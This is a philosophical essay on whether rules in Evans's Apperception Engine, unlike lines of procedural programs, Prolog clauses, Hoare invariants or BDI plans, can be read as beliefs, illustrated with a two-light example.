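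The frame axiom also affects actual predictions. In the engine's four-rule theory, it keeps a light on for a second step. No rule states that the light stays on, but this is a claim about the lights and could be false. Reichgelt, reviewing research on reasoning about knowledge and belief, reports a common argument for using logic in AI, which is that it lets people determine what a representation means independently of the inference machinery. That may hold for each of the four rules individually, but not for their joint predictions. Under an interpreter with no frame axiom, the same four rules would leave a light that had just reached p1 neither on nor off.

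Other systems handle persistence differently. XHAIL, a system by Oliver Ray that also learns rules along with starting facts, stores a general theory of change and persistence as explicit background knowledge. The system of Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama has no frame axiom, so it must learn rules for the facts that stay the same as well as for those that change. In the Apperception Engine, persistence is part of the code, so a line-by-line reader will leave it out of the system's beliefs. A whole-program reader has good reason to include it, as a belief the system cannot give up.

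The same goes for the assumption that some rule explains every change. Evans distinguishes between believing a particular rule that explains a change and believing only that some such rule exists. Most people who see a light go out have only the second, weaker belief. The engine's language can't express that belief because its rules can't refer to rules. Evans chose the stronger reading of Kant on this point partly because an agent with only the weaker belief could not anticipate anything.

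### True in the model, true of the world

Logicians often call a sentence true when they mean that it is true in a model, which for rules in a program is a much weaker property than the word "true" suggests. Take a program with one fact, `on(a)`, and one rule, `on(X) → warm(X)`. A model here is a set of ground atoms that makes every line of the program true. The set containing `on(a)` and `warm(a)` is a model, and so is the larger set that also contains `on(b)` and `warm(b)`. The set containing only `on(a)` is not, because the rule fails for *a*. Every program in Datalog, the simpler logical language that the engine's language extends, has exactly one smallest model, which a computer finds by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A theory's trace plays a similar role for facts that change over time.

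The rule about warmth is true in the smallest model because the computer added `warm(a)` to make it true. Whether lamps get warm has nothing to do with it. In the same way, the causal and static rules of a hopeless theory are as true in its own trace as those of a perfect theory. (Constraints are different, because the interpreter doesn't add atoms to satisfy them. They can fail in a theory's trace, and the engine then rejects the theory.)

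A belief must be able to turn out false of the world, and the engine's rules can. Being true in its own theory's trace isn't enough to make a rule a belief, because by that standard no rule could ever be mistaken. The seven theories that mispredicted the last step of a cellular automaton each contained something false of the automaton, even though every rule was true in its own theory's trace.

When a learned theory makes a false prediction, we can't always tell which part of the theory is false. The rule `on(X) ⊃– off(X)` can fail more or less by itself, because "on" and "off" are what the sensors report. But suppose light *a* is on at step 11, when the six-rule theory implies that it is off. The false part might be `p3(X) → off(X)`, `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)`, or the starting fact `p2(a)`, and reading them as beliefs doesn't tell us which. People's theories have the same problem, and we still call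 their parts beliefs. But it makes the truth conditions of these lines less clear than the English translations in the table suggest.

### Not believing and believing not

Someone outside a locked room can lack the belief that the light inside is on without believing that it is off. *Formalizing a Deductively Open Belief Space* likewise distinguishes not accepting a stored proposition from believing its negation.

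A missing atom means different things in the engine's data and in its theories. At step 5 of the two-light record, there is no atom about light *a*, which means only that the sensor gave no reading. State 5 of the trace also lacks `on(a)`, but it contains `off(a)`, and a constraint makes the two incompatible. Only the fact and the constraint together amount to a belief that light *a* is not on. The language has no word for "not", so negation can be expressed in a theory only in this way.

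The interpreter, by contrast, has two kinds of negation, and the frame axiom uses both. A fact carries over to the next step if the program has *not* established that the fact does *not* hold there. The first "not" marks the absence of a conclusion, and the second marks a conclusion that the fact is false.

In a theory that meets the unity conditions, the constraints require every light to be either on or off in every state. Evans and colleagues prove that such a theory always gives each sensor some value at each step, which they count as an advantage because it lets the engine fill any gap. This is rather demanding as a picture of belief, since the system has a definite view about both lights at step 1 even though the record contains no readings for that step.

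The one exception is the empty theory that the error-tolerant version returns for the ten-step record. It contains only the constraint that every light is on or off, and every state in its trace is empty. If we read the states as descriptions of the world, a missing atom means "false", so each light is neither on nor off, which breaks the constraint. If we read them as sets of beliefs, a missing atom means only "not believed", so the system can consistently believe that each light is on or off without having a belief about which.

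### One content, several sets of lines

If each line is a belief, it ought to matter how a theory divides into lines. Suppose that someone replaces the three static rules of the six-rule theory with two:

```
p3(X) → off(X)
off(X) → p3(X)
```

The constraints require each light to be on or off and to be in exactly one of three positions. Given those constraints, the two rules are logically equivalent to the original three, because both sets make a light off in position 3 and on in the other two. Someone who reads each rule as a separate belief would count three beliefs in one version and two in the other, although both versions exclude the same situations.

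But the shorter version doesn't work in the engine, because the interpreter uses rules only from left to right and so can't derive `on(a)` from `p2(a)`. A person who believed the two rules and the constraints could work out that a light in position 2 is on. So a stored sentence's truth condition doesn't determine what the sentence does in a system. Two systems could store rules that are true in exactly the same situations, while only one of them could derive that light *a* is on.

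Some versions of the theory differ in content but give the same results for the two lights. Replacing `p3(X) → off(X)` with `p2(X) ⊃– off(X)` keeps the length at 16. From the same starting facts, it also gives the same trace at every step, because in this theory a light only gets to position 3 from position 2. The two rules aren't equivalent, since they would give different results for a light that started in position 3. Neither light starts there, so observing them would never favour one rule over the other.

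When several theories tie for the lowest cost, the solver returns one of them, and nothing about the lights determines which. Theories with quite different contents can also tie. The engine found two theories of length 15 for the two lights, and only one of them has a third sensor, so the definition of the task doesn't determine whether the system ends up believing that there is a third sensor.

Ties between theories are probably not an objection to calling the result a belief. People also settle on one explanation when others would fit, and a belief reached arbitrarily is badly supported but still a belief. Evans reports that Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum, who built a similar rule learner, make the same point, noting that people typically consider only a handful of rival theories and often just one. But because of the ties, we can't infer from a line in the learned theory that the data required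 it.

### One wrong reading

Evans and colleagues give a case in which the engine's beliefs look worse than arbitrary. A sensor *a* reads p at nineteen of twenty steps, but at step 3 it reads q, by mistake. The basic engine has to explain every reading, and it finds this theory, which starts with `p(a)` and `c1(a)`:

```
c1(X) ⊃– c2(X)
c2(X) ⊃– q(X)
q(X) → c3(X)
c3(X) ⊃– p(X)
```

The invented predicates c1, c2 and c3 exclude one another and work as a counter. At step 1 the sensor is in c1 and reads p. At step 2 it is in c2 and, by the frame axiom, still reads p. At step 3 it reads q, which puts it in c3. From step 4 onwards it stays in c3 and reads p.

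Each rule translates into English as easily as the rules about the lights do. `c2(X) ⊃– q(X)` means that anything in c2 will read q at the next step. But this general belief rests on one wrong reading, and the counter lets it apply only once. The rules therefore contain a hidden date, much as `q(a)` contained a name. The theory will keep predicting correctly as long as the sensor keeps reading p, so later correct predictions would not be evidence for the rules that produced the q.

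Most people would conclude that the third reading was a mistake. The engine can't reach that conclusion, because its theories can describe only sensors and their properties, not readings. The error-tolerant version handles the case better, but it doesn't form that belief either. It scores a theory by its length plus a penalty for each reading the theory fails to match. With a penalty of 1 per missed reading, the counting theory scores 10, and a theory with only the starting fact `p(a)` scores 2 (1 for its length and 1 for the missed reading). The system selects the theory with the lower score, which doesn't account for the q.

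### Degrees of belief

Evans and colleagues' scoring method assigns a theory of length *n* a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional atom halves that probability. The theory with the best score is then the most probable one given the data.

The three rival theories of the two lights have lengths of 12 (the third light), 16 (the hidden dials) and 17 (the ring of cells). Only length affects their relative probabilities, which are in the ratio 32 to 2 to 1. If these were the only candidates, a system with degrees of belief would be about 91% confident of the third light, 6% of the dials and 3% of the cells. The engine keeps the theory with the third light and discards the numbers, so it stores nothing that represents doubt about whether the third light exists.

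The rules inside a theory have no degrees either. Every rule is strict, which Evans lists among the system's limitations. A theory can't contain a rule that normally holds but has exceptions, or one that allows two different outcomes. Because a single exception makes a rule false, the truth conditions are sharp, but the engine can't represent many of the general beliefs people have, such as that birds fly.

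In *The self-organization of beliefs*, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines a belief in his reasoning system, NARS, as a statement with a pair of numbers that he calls its truth-value. The statement that birds are animals might have the value <0.9; 0.8>. The first number, the frequency, measures how far the system's experience supports the statement, and the second, the confidence, grows with the amount of evidence. From "swans are birds" and "swans swim", NARS can conclude that birds swim, but with low confidence because the conclusion rests on one case. NARS can also hold the same statement twice, with different values derived from different evidence, and it pools the evidence when it processes them together.

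NARS would have little trouble with the sensor that once read q, since nineteen p's out of twenty would give a frequency of 0.95. But its "truth-values" summarise the system's experience so far, so they are not truth values in the sense that matters for Evans's claim. Wang states that the ultimate aim of organising them is to connect goals to actions efficiently, not to reach a "true description" of the world. One penguin falsifies the strict rule that every bird flies, but in NARS it would lower the frequency of "birds fly" and slightly raise the confidence.

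## Why a line of a procedural program cannot be read as a belief

A short procedure can reproduce the two lights' pattern as well as the six-rule theory does. This one stores each light's position as a number:

```
1  a := 2
2  b := 1
3  repeat forever:
4      show each light as on if its number is below 3, otherwise off
5      b := a
6      a := a + 1
7      if a > 3 then a := 1
```

Line 3 makes the computer run lines 4 to 7 once per time step. Light *a* goes through positions 2, 3, 1, 2 and so on, and *b* goes through 1, 2, 3, 1. These are the positions the theory gives them, so the two programs give the same readings at every step. The procedure gets *b*'s position by copying *a*'s, which works because *b* is one step behind *a*.

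### What a command means

We can write the contents of memory as a pair of numbers, (a, b). Line 5 turns any pair (a, b) into (a, a), and line 6 turns (a, b) into (a + 1, b). So the meaning of a command is a function that takes one memory state and returns another. Ellis and colleagues rely on this when they translate their picture-drawing programs for a solver, treating imperative commands as shorthand for a program without commands, in which each step receives the current state and passes on a new one.

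A function, such as doubling, is neither true nor false. A command can fail, but a failed command is not a false claim. Without line 1, the program would have no number for light *a* when it reached line 4, and in most languages it would stop with an error. Physical commands can also fail. In *Beyond imitation* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues, 2018), two robots ran learned programs made up of commands such as grabbing an object and moving it. The more reliable robot succeeded in over 90% of trials, and its failures came from objects slipping out of the gripper.

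### Looking for a belief in each line

Someone determined to find beliefs in the procedure could still pair each line with a sentence about the lights.

| Line | Closest sentence about the lights | What happens without the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light *a* starts in position 2 | Error |
| 2 | Light *b* starts in position 1 | Error |
| 3 | The pattern never ends | The program shows step 1 and stops |
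| 4 | Lights are on in positions 1 and 2 and off in 3 | The program shows nothing |
| 5 | *b* will be where *a* is now | *b* stays on forever |
| 6 | *a* will be one position higher | Both lights stay on forever |
| 7 | After position 3 comes position 1 | Each light goes off and stays off |

The sentence for line 6 is false, because light *a* goes from position 3 to position 1, and there is no position 4. Yet the procedure never makes a wrong prediction, because line 7 corrects the number before line 4 uses it. If line 6 were a belief, we would have to attribute a false belief to a program whose predictions are all correct.

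The memory passes through states that don't correspond to any moment in the lights' history. In the first pass through the loop, it goes from (2, 1) to (2, 2) to (3, 2). The first pair describes the lights at step 1 and the last describes them at step 2, but the lights are never both in position 2. Only lines 5 to 7 taken together match a change in the world. We could turn those three lines into a single claim, that the lights change as the numbers do, and programmers do sometimes attach true-or-false assertions to points in a program, but this wouldn't give us a claim for each line.

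Lines 1 and 2 are the hardest cases for Evans. The command `a := 2` plays much the same role as the starting fact `p2(a)`, and many programming languages write it as `a = 2`, which looks like an equation. After either program has loaded its starting values, something in memory represents light *a* as being in position 2, and that representation could be wrong. So even in a procedural program, a stored number can have a truth condition, provided that we know what the number stands for. But the command that stored it has no truth condition, so this doesn't refute Evans's claim, which is about lines of code.

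Evans also made the point more cautiously about Sokoban, writing that if the program had been procedural, it would have been much less clear what beliefs, if any, it represented. The table supports that version too, because most of the lines suggest a sentence about the lights, but the reader has to supply that sentence and check it against the rest of the program.

### Moving and repeating lines

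Suppose we move line 5 to the end of the loop, after line 7. The command is still `b := a`, but now it copies *a*'s new position instead of its old one, so the two lights match from step 2 onwards. The sentence closest to the line changes from "*b* will be where *a* is now" to "*b* is where *a* is". In the procedure, only the line's position shows that difference, whereas a rule in the engine's language has one arrow if it is causal and another if it is static.

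The effect of line 5 also depends on what other lines do to *a*. Swapping lines 5 and 6 has a stranger effect than moving line 5 to the end. After the swap, *b* copies the number 4 from *a* before line 7 corrects it, so *b* is on for one step and off for two, the reverse of its real pattern.

Repeating a line can also change what a procedural program does, whereas writing down a belief twice doesn't add another belief. One program that Ellis and colleagues learned draws the same shape three times in a straight line. It contains the command `move(distance[0], 0deg)` twice, and each copy moves the pen forward by the same distance. If we deleted the second copy as a duplicate, the third shape would land on top of the second.

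We can represent a rule's truth condition as the set of possible histories of the lights in which the rule is true. Two rules are both true in the histories that belong to both sets, and this overlap is the same whichever rule comes first and however often either one appears. In a theory, as Evans and colleagues define it, the rules form a set, so they have no order. Commands, by contrast, run one after another, and their order and repetition usually affect the result.

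Some pairs of commands can be reordered without changing the result. If *b* had its own dial instead of copying *a*, the block of lines that turned one dial could swap places with the block that turned the other. These blocks still wouldn't be true or false. So sensitivity to order is a useful sign that lines are commands rather than beliefs, but the argument can't depend on it.

### Rules depend on each other too

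One could object that rules are not independent either, and that the theory is just as fragile as the procedure if we judge by the effect of a deletion. If we delete `p3(X) ⊃– p1(X)` from the six-rule theory, both lights reach position 3 and stay off, which also happens when we delete line 7 of the procedure.

Deleting a rule can even add predictions, whereas removing a premise in ordinary logic can only take conclusions away. Without `p3(X) → off(X)`, nothing ever switches a light off, so the frame axiom keeps both lights on forever. The shortened theory predicts that light *a* is on at step 2, contradicting both the full theory and the record. Deleting `p2(X) → on(X)` hardly matters. After step 1, every light that enters position 2 is already on and stays on by the frame axiom, so the only reading lost is light *a*'s at step 1. The engine would still reject the result, because light *a*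 would be neither on nor off at that step. A reader could not predict from the wording of the two rules that deleting the first would do much more damage than deleting the second.

Deleting a constraint is worse, as it was for the single flipping light. Without the constraint that a light cannot be on and off at once, light *a* is both by step 2.

The reply is correct about a rule's consequences, which the interpreter derives from the rule together with everything else in the theory, and which can change whenever anything else does. But these consequences are distinct from the rule's truth condition. The rule `on(X) ⊃– off(X)` is true if and only if everything that is on at one step is off at the next. If "on" and "off" are what the sensors report, someone can check this against the lights without knowing which other rules the theory contains or whether they are true.

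When a rule uses invented predicates, its truth condition is only partly independent of the other rules. We can't check `p2(X) ⊃– p3(X)` without some idea of what positions 2 and 3 are, which we get from the other rules. Removing `p3(X) → off(X)` takes away the only direct link between position 3 and anything a sensor reports, so it arguably changes what "position 3" means. The rule therefore has an independent truth condition only once its vocabulary has a meaning. By contrast, the command `b := a` has no truth condition even though we have already agreed that the number *a* in the procedure stands for the position of light *a*.

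### Reasoning backwards

Another apparent advantage of declarative theories is that the engine can reason backwards with them. Given readings from step 2 onwards, it can infer that both lights were on at step 1, whereas a procedure seems to run only forwards.

But the engine searches for starting facts that fit the record; it doesn't run its rules backwards either. Evans and colleagues point out that the system of Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama, which also learns declarative rules, can only predict future values because it has no initial conditions. Declarative rules alone are therefore not enough to infer past values.

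A solver can also reason from a finished drawing back to where an imperative program must have started. Ellis and colleagues treat each picture as the output of an unknown program run on unknown inputs, and their solver finds both at once. For the program that draws three shapes in a line, the inputs include the shape, the spacing, and the pen's starting position and direction. The solver first looks for any program and inputs that fit, then keeps searching for ones with a shorter total description until it can't find any.

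We can do the same by hand with the two-light procedure. We run the loop from each of the nine possible pairs of starting positions and compare the results with the record. Only the three pairs with *a* in position 2 match, so light *a* must have been on at step 1. All three starting positions for *b* fit the record, because line 5 overwrites *b*'s starting number before step 2 and the record has no reading for step 1. Light *b* would be on in two of those positions and off in the third, so we can't tell whether it was on at step 1.

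Commands do not in themselves cause this failure. If we rewrite the procedure so that *b* turns its own dial, only one pair fits, and *b* must also have been on at step 1. A set of rules can lose information in the same way if it sends two different positions to the same next one. Recovering the past depends on how much of it the later states preserve and on whether the system searches for a starting state.

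### The two systems Evans contrasts with his own

Evans and colleagues describe both languages in the program-synthesis system of Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum as imperative. That is right for the picture language, which controls a "turtle", a pen that draws as it moves across the page. But that language also includes lines of the form `borders(i, j)`, which record that one drawn shape touches another. These lines look very much like ground atoms, and they can be true or false of a picture.

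The verb language has no commands that change a state. The best program that Ellis and colleagues found for English verbs has one line for each form of the verb. The line for forms such as "running" amounts to

`PROG = stem + ing`

The line for the progressive form adds "-ing" to the stem, with the ending written in phonetic symbols. We naturally read this as the claim that any verb's progressive form is its stem plus "-ing", which could be false and surely is for some language. The line for the past tense adds one ending if the stem ends in a sound like *t* or *d*, another if it ends in any other voiced sound, and *t* otherwise. The "otherwise" clause depends on the clauses before it, as a command depends on the commands before it. But the whole line states a general rule of English, to which irregular verbs such as "run" are exceptions. The learner consistently recovered the regular rules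 from samples of only seven verbs with five forms each.

So Evans's criticism applies to the lines that move the turtle and draw shapes. It doesn't apply to everything the system learns.

His second, deeper contrast is with Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. They showed a learner pairs of schematic pictures of objects on a table, before and after a rearrangement, and had it find a program that turned the first picture into the second. The programs run on a simulated computer with a movable gaze, a hand, and a "blackboard" for imagined objects. The system learned 535 of 546 concepts, such as stacking green objects on the right. The learned programs then worked on all 50 test images per concept, which had different objects and backgrounds.

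Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues treat a concept as a procedure for changing a scene, while Evans treats it as a predicate that can appear in a sentence. Neither is true or false by itself, so this isn't yet a disagreement about belief. But predicates are used to make claims, which are true or false. Adding a name to `on` makes a claim, whereas adding an object to "stack" makes another command.

Their learned programs also show that a line can be misleading when read in isolation. In one task, the first object has to move to the right edge and the second has to take its old place. The program grabs the first object, looks at it, and moves it away while the gaze stays where it was. It then moves the second object to where the gaze is pointing. The command to look at the first object stores a location, but a reader can tell this only from a later line. Another program arranges small circles in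 a ring by imagining a large circle and pushing the small ones towards it. The large circle is in neither the starting picture nor the final one. The line that imagines it would be false if read as a belief that the circle exists, but the program needs that line to do the task correctly.

The researchers deliberately chose an imperative language, reporting that it suited their purpose better and seemed "subjectively more adequate to describe the thought process associated to a concept". It also made the search for programs much easier, because each instruction reads from and writes to its own fixed memories, so programs need fewer variables. In the engine, by contrast, each additional variable multiplies the work. But because a line doesn't state its dependence on these memories, it is hard to read by itself.

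A procedure can still support a judgement. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues note that someone who has the program for a concept can also check whether a pair of pictures shows that concept, by running the program on the first picture and comparing the result with the second. For example, the system can work out whether "This pair shows green objects being stacked on the right" is true. It has to run the whole program to make that judgement, because no single line contains it.

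### The older argument about facts and procedures

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would hold sentences in a formal language, deduce their immediate consequences, and act whenever it deduced an imperative sentence. McCarthy observed that people instruct machines mainly with imperatives, but instruct each other mainly with declarative sentences about the situation, plus a few imperatives for what they want. He wanted a program that people could improve just by telling it things, without knowing how it worked inside.

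McCarthy listed advantages of both procedures and declarative sentences. A machine carries out a procedure faster because the steps are already laid out, and the procedure requires no previous knowledge. Declarative sentences can draw on previous knowledge and have logical consequences. Their meaning depends much less on their order, which makes it "easier to have after-thoughts", and their effect depends less on the system's previous state.

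The two lights show what McCarthy meant by after-thoughts. Suppose we learn of a third light, *c*, that follows one step behind *b*. Leaving aside the relation `r`, we add a new name and one new fact, `p3(c)`, to the theory. The fact can go anywhere in the list, and the six rules already cover the new light. The procedure needs a starting value for *c* and the command `c := b`, which has to go before line 5. If the command goes just after line 5, *c* will match *b* from step 2 onwards instead of following one step behind.

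A programmer who expected more lights could have avoided this by storing the positions in a list and having the same few lines update every entry. Adding a third light would then take one new entry here as well. But that entry would be a stored fact, not a command, so the procedure would be easier to extend because it had become partly declarative.

McCarthy's claims are comparative, since he writes "much less dependent" rather than "independent". This fits what happened when we deleted rules, because the rules' effects depended on the frame axiom and on each other. McCarthy was also arguing about how best to instruct a machine, not about what it believes. A difference of degree is enough for his argument, but not for Evans's claim.

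Around 1970 many researchers chose instead to represent knowledge as procedures. In Carl Hewitt's language PLANNER, a programmer could write a general statement such as "every dog has an owner" as the procedure "to show that something has an owner, try to show that it is a dog." Terry Winograd used PLANNER in SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about toy blocks on a table and moved them on request. SHRDLU stored simple facts as assertions, but it stored much of its other knowledge, including its grammar, as programs.

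Efficiency was a large part of the case for procedures. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, described systems that store everything as logical sentences and search for proofs with a uniform method. Such a method will eventually find almost any proof that exists, but Winograd estimated that doubling the number of facts squares the running time, so the time grows exponentially with the number of facts. These systems also had nothing like a person's sense of which facts are likely to be relevant, guidance that a procedure can include.

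The other benefit was flexibility in describing processes. Winograd conceded that for a very simple grammar, a program differs little from a list of rules, except that it makes the order of the steps explicit. The advantage appears with a word like "and", which SHRDLU handled by running a small program that looked for another phrase of the kind it had just found. Goldstein and Papert generalised this outlook in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, arguing that intelligence rests on using large amounts of varied knowledge "in procedural ways" and not on a few uniform principles.

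This made it harder for the proceduralists to add knowledge. Winograd listed it as a shortcoming of SHRDLU that it could accept only a limited range of declarative information from the user. In the 1974 lectures he also granted that learning would be easiest if each fact were its own module, so that a system could accumulate them, but he denied that any realistic system works like this, because new facts interact with old ones. He went on to sketch a representation that combined features of both approaches, and in 1975 he published "Frame Representations and the Declarative/Procedural Controversy".

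The Apperception Engine has the same trade-off. People can read and extend its theories much as McCarthy hoped, and running a finished theory takes little computation, but finding one is slow.

*Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy*, a University at Buffalo bibliography, begins with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's paper "Knowing How and Knowing That". Ryle argued that knowing how to do something, such as playing chess well, doesn't consist in knowing a set of truths about it. Other philosophers hold that know-how is itself knowledge of truths. If Ryle is right, a procedure can embody knowledge without containing any beliefs, so the two-light procedure can embody just as much knowledge about the lights even if `b := a` isn't a belief.

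ACT-R, a psychological model of the mind developed by John Anderson and colleagues, stores facts in a declarative memory and skills, as if-then rules, in a procedural memory. One of these rules might be "if the light is in position 3, set it to position 1". It looks almost the same as the engine's `p3(X) ⊃– p1(X)`, but its second half is an action, so the rule as a whole is not true or false. An if-then rule is therefore a candidate for belief only if its "then" part is a claim rather than a command.

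## Programs that carry both readings

Some if-then lines work both as claims and as commands. Programs in Prolog, a language from the early 1970s, consist largely of such lines. This one describes a circuit:

```
feeds(battery, switch).
feeds(switch, lamp).
live(battery).
live(X) :- feeds(Y, X), live(Y).
```

The first three lines are facts, and `:-` in the fourth means "if". Read as a statement, the fourth line means that X is live if Y feeds X and Y is live. Prolog also uses this line as a procedure for showing that X is live. It looks for something that feeds X, then tries to show that this thing is live. Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, built a general account on this double reading in "Algorithm = Logic + Control" (1979). The logic is the set of clauses, which determines what follows from the program. The control is how the computer uses the clauses, which should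 affect only how efficiently it reaches an answer.

A line of a program can have both a procedural reading and a truth condition. The Apperception Engine's rules have truth conditions, and they also have a procedural reading because the interpreter uses them to build each state. The command `b := a` has only a procedural reading.

### Clause order and the cut

Prolog doesn't separate logic from control as neatly as Kowalski's equation does. It tries clauses from top to bottom, and the conditions within a clause from left to right. Suppose we rewrite the rule as `live(X) :- live(Y), feeds(Y, X)` and move it above the fact about the battery. The rule still means the same thing, because the order of two conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference. But if we now ask whether the lamp is live, Prolog starts by looking for something live. To find it, Prolog tries the same rule, which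 starts the same search again, and this repeats until the computer runs out of memory without Prolog ever reaching the fact about the battery.

The reordered program gives no answer rather than a wrong one. Its clauses are still true of the same circuits, and "the lamp is live" still follows from them. On Konolige's account, a system believes only what it can derive, so the reordering would remove the system's belief about the lamp without changing what any of the clauses mean.

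The cut, written `!`, is more of a problem. It commits Prolog to the clause it is in and stops it from trying later ones. A programmer could use it to state which positions of the two lights' dials show as on:

```
shows(3, off) :- !.
shows(P, on).
```

For position 3, Prolog returns "off", and the cut stops it from trying the second clause. Positions 1 and 2 don't match the first clause, so Prolog returns "on" for them. All three answers are correct. But read as a statement, the second clause means that every position shows "on", which is false of position 3. The same problem arose with `a := a + 1`, where the closest sentence was false although the program's predictions were correct.

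The cut can also produce wrong answers. If we ask what position 3 shows, the program answers "off". But if we ask whether position 3 shows "on", the first clause doesn't match, because it is about "off", so Prolog never reaches the cut and the second clause gives the answer "yes".

Writing the second clause as `shows(P, on) :- P < 3` fixes this. Each clause is now true on its own, and the cut only saves time. Prolog programmers call a cut "red" if it changes the program's answers and "green" if, like this one, it doesn't. In a program without red cuts, each clause can still be read as a belief. A red cut turns the clauses below it into "otherwise" clauses, which have to be read together with the ones above. The Apperception Engine's language has no cut, and its interpreter applies every rule whose conditions hold, so this problem doesn't affect Evans's claim about his own rules.

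### Statements about a procedure

Ten years before Kowalski showed how a computer could use claims as procedures, the computer scientist Tony Hoare had attached claims to procedures. The basic formula in Hoare's "An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming" (1969) consists of a statement, a piece of program and a second statement. It means that if the first statement is true before the program runs, and the program finishes, the second will be true afterwards. For a loop, the useful kind of statement is an invariant, which is true after each pass through the loop if it was true before that pass.

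The two-light procedure starts with *a* at 2 and *b* at 1, and its loop shows the lights (line 4) and then updates the numbers:

```
5      b := a
6      a := a + 1
7      if a > 3 then a := 1
```

One invariant is that *a* is the position after *b*, where 1 comes after 3. We can prove it by applying Hoare's rule for assignments, working upwards from the end of the loop. By that rule, a statement is true after `x := E` if the same statement, with E in place of x, was true before.

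| Point in the loop | What has to be true there |
|---|---|
| After line 7 | *a* is the position after *b* |
| Before line 7 | Either *a* is at most 3 and is the position after *b*, or *a* is more than 3 and *b* is 3 |
| Before line 6 | Either *a* is at most 2 and *a* + 1 is the position after *b*, or *a* is more than 2 and *b* is 3 |
| Before line 5 | *a* is 1, 2 or 3 |

If *a* is the position after *b*, then *a* is 1, 2 or 3, so each pass leaves the invariant true. It is true at the start because 2 comes after 1. It is therefore true every time line 4 shows the lights, although it is false just after line 5, when the two numbers are equal. Since *a* and *b* are never both 3 at line 4, the procedure never shows both lights off.

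The invariant is a true general statement that belongs to an imperative program, which raises the question of whether the system believes it. Its proof is about numbers in memory, and to get a claim about the lights from it, someone has to add that the numbers stand for the lights' positions. Suppose the bulb in light *b* burns out, so that at some steps both lights are off. "The two lights are never off together" is now false, but the invariant and its proof still hold. The invariant is guaranteed to be true of the procedure in much the same way as a rule is guaranteed to be true in its own theory's trace.

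The procedure also runs the same way whether or not anyone writes the invariant down. It has many other invariants (the numbers are never equal, and neither is ever more than 3 when line 4 runs), and an analyst picks one according to what they want to prove, so I would say the invariant states the analyst's belief about the program. The six-rule theory differs from this less than it seems to. It also implies that the lights are never off together, but no rule states this and the interpreter never derives it, so in both cases a person has to work it out.

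A programmer can put such a statement into the code. With the line `assert a != b`, the computer checks at each pass that the numbers differ, and stops if they don't. The line is a command, but it contains a condition that is true or false and that now affects what the program does. If the program also had a sensor, its programmer could add an assertion that light *a*'s reading matches what line 4 shows. That assertion could fail because of something the light did. It is about as close to a belief as one line of a procedure gets, and Evans's claim that no such line can be interpreted as a belief seems too strong for it. But the assertion only checks the prediction that the other lines make.

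A specification language goes further and replaces the commands altogether. TLA+, which engineers use to describe systems before building them, marks a value at the next step with a prime. As Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains, the formula `light="green" && light'="red"` is true if the light changes from green to red. In this notation, the whole update of the two lights comes to two equations:

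```
b' = a
a' = if a = 3 then 1 else a + 1
```

Each equation makes a claim about the lights that can be false, and their order doesn't matter because neither changes a value that the other uses. Line 5 of the procedure corresponds to the first equation, and lines 6 and 7 together correspond to the second. So a procedure can contain all the information in a set of claims without its lines matching the claims one to one. Someone also has to write the equations separately from the procedure.

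### Proofs that a machine writes

Until recently, writing such statements was slow, skilled work. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the project behind Dafny, a programming language for verified software, gives the example of CompCert, a compiler whose correctness proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Even when a tool finds much of the proof automatically, programmers often have to supply loop invariants and other annotations. The Dafny project therefore proposed having language models add them.

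By October 2026 this worked on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and cover 239 entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They guarantee, within a model of a particular processor and operating system, that the program exits normally on inputs under 64 megabytes.

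In October 2026, Claude attached a great many proved statements to these libraries. The statements weren't in the code, and its original programmers hadn't written them. It would be odd to say that the libraries acquired beliefs as a result, because the statements were added from outside and a proof doesn't change how the code runs. The statements are also about whether the code crashes, not about anything the code represents.

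Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, and they think choosing these is now the bottleneck. Programmers also use the word "invariant" for what ought to be true of a program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the "implicit rules" for how software should work, and calls those rules the software's invariants. A program with a logic bug breaks such a rule, so the rule must describe what the developers want rather than what the program does, which makes it even less plausible as a belief of the program.

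### Agents with facts and plans

Some designers deliberately built the division between claims and commands into their systems. A belief-desire-intention agent has separate stores for what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it is committed to doing. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. *A Formal Specification of dMARS* (d'Inverno, Kinny and colleagues, 1998) describes one such system in detail. dMARS descends from the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987, which engineers applied to fault diagnosis on the space shuttle and to air traffic management.

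A dMARS agent's beliefs are ground atoms or their negations, much like the facts in a Prolog program, and they may be incomplete or wrong. The agent also has a library of plans, which d'Inverno and colleagues call its "procedural knowledge, or know-how". In their example, a plan for making tea, the trigger is being thirsty, the context condition is having tea bags, and the body is to get boiling water, add a tea bag to a cup and add the water. Getting boiling water is a subgoal, for which the agent looks up another plan. It can carry out the other two steps directly. At each cycle, the interpreter notes new events, finds the plans that match one of them, picks a plan and executes a step. The programmer writes all the plans in advance, and the agent can't invent new ones.

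This agent has particular beliefs but no general ones, at least on a line-by-line reading. The sentence about beliefs in Evans and colleagues mentions only rules and constraints, so it covers general beliefs but not particular ones.

The tea plan does depend on the general assumption that a tea bag and boiling water make tea. If the tea bags are empty, the agent follows the plan and gets a cup of hot water. In dMARS, a plan can also add beliefs to the store when it succeeds, and it succeeds if the agent reaches the end of it. So the agent might now falsely believe that it has tea, even though no line of the plan is false. The context condition, that the agent has tea bags, was true, and in any case the agent only tests it.

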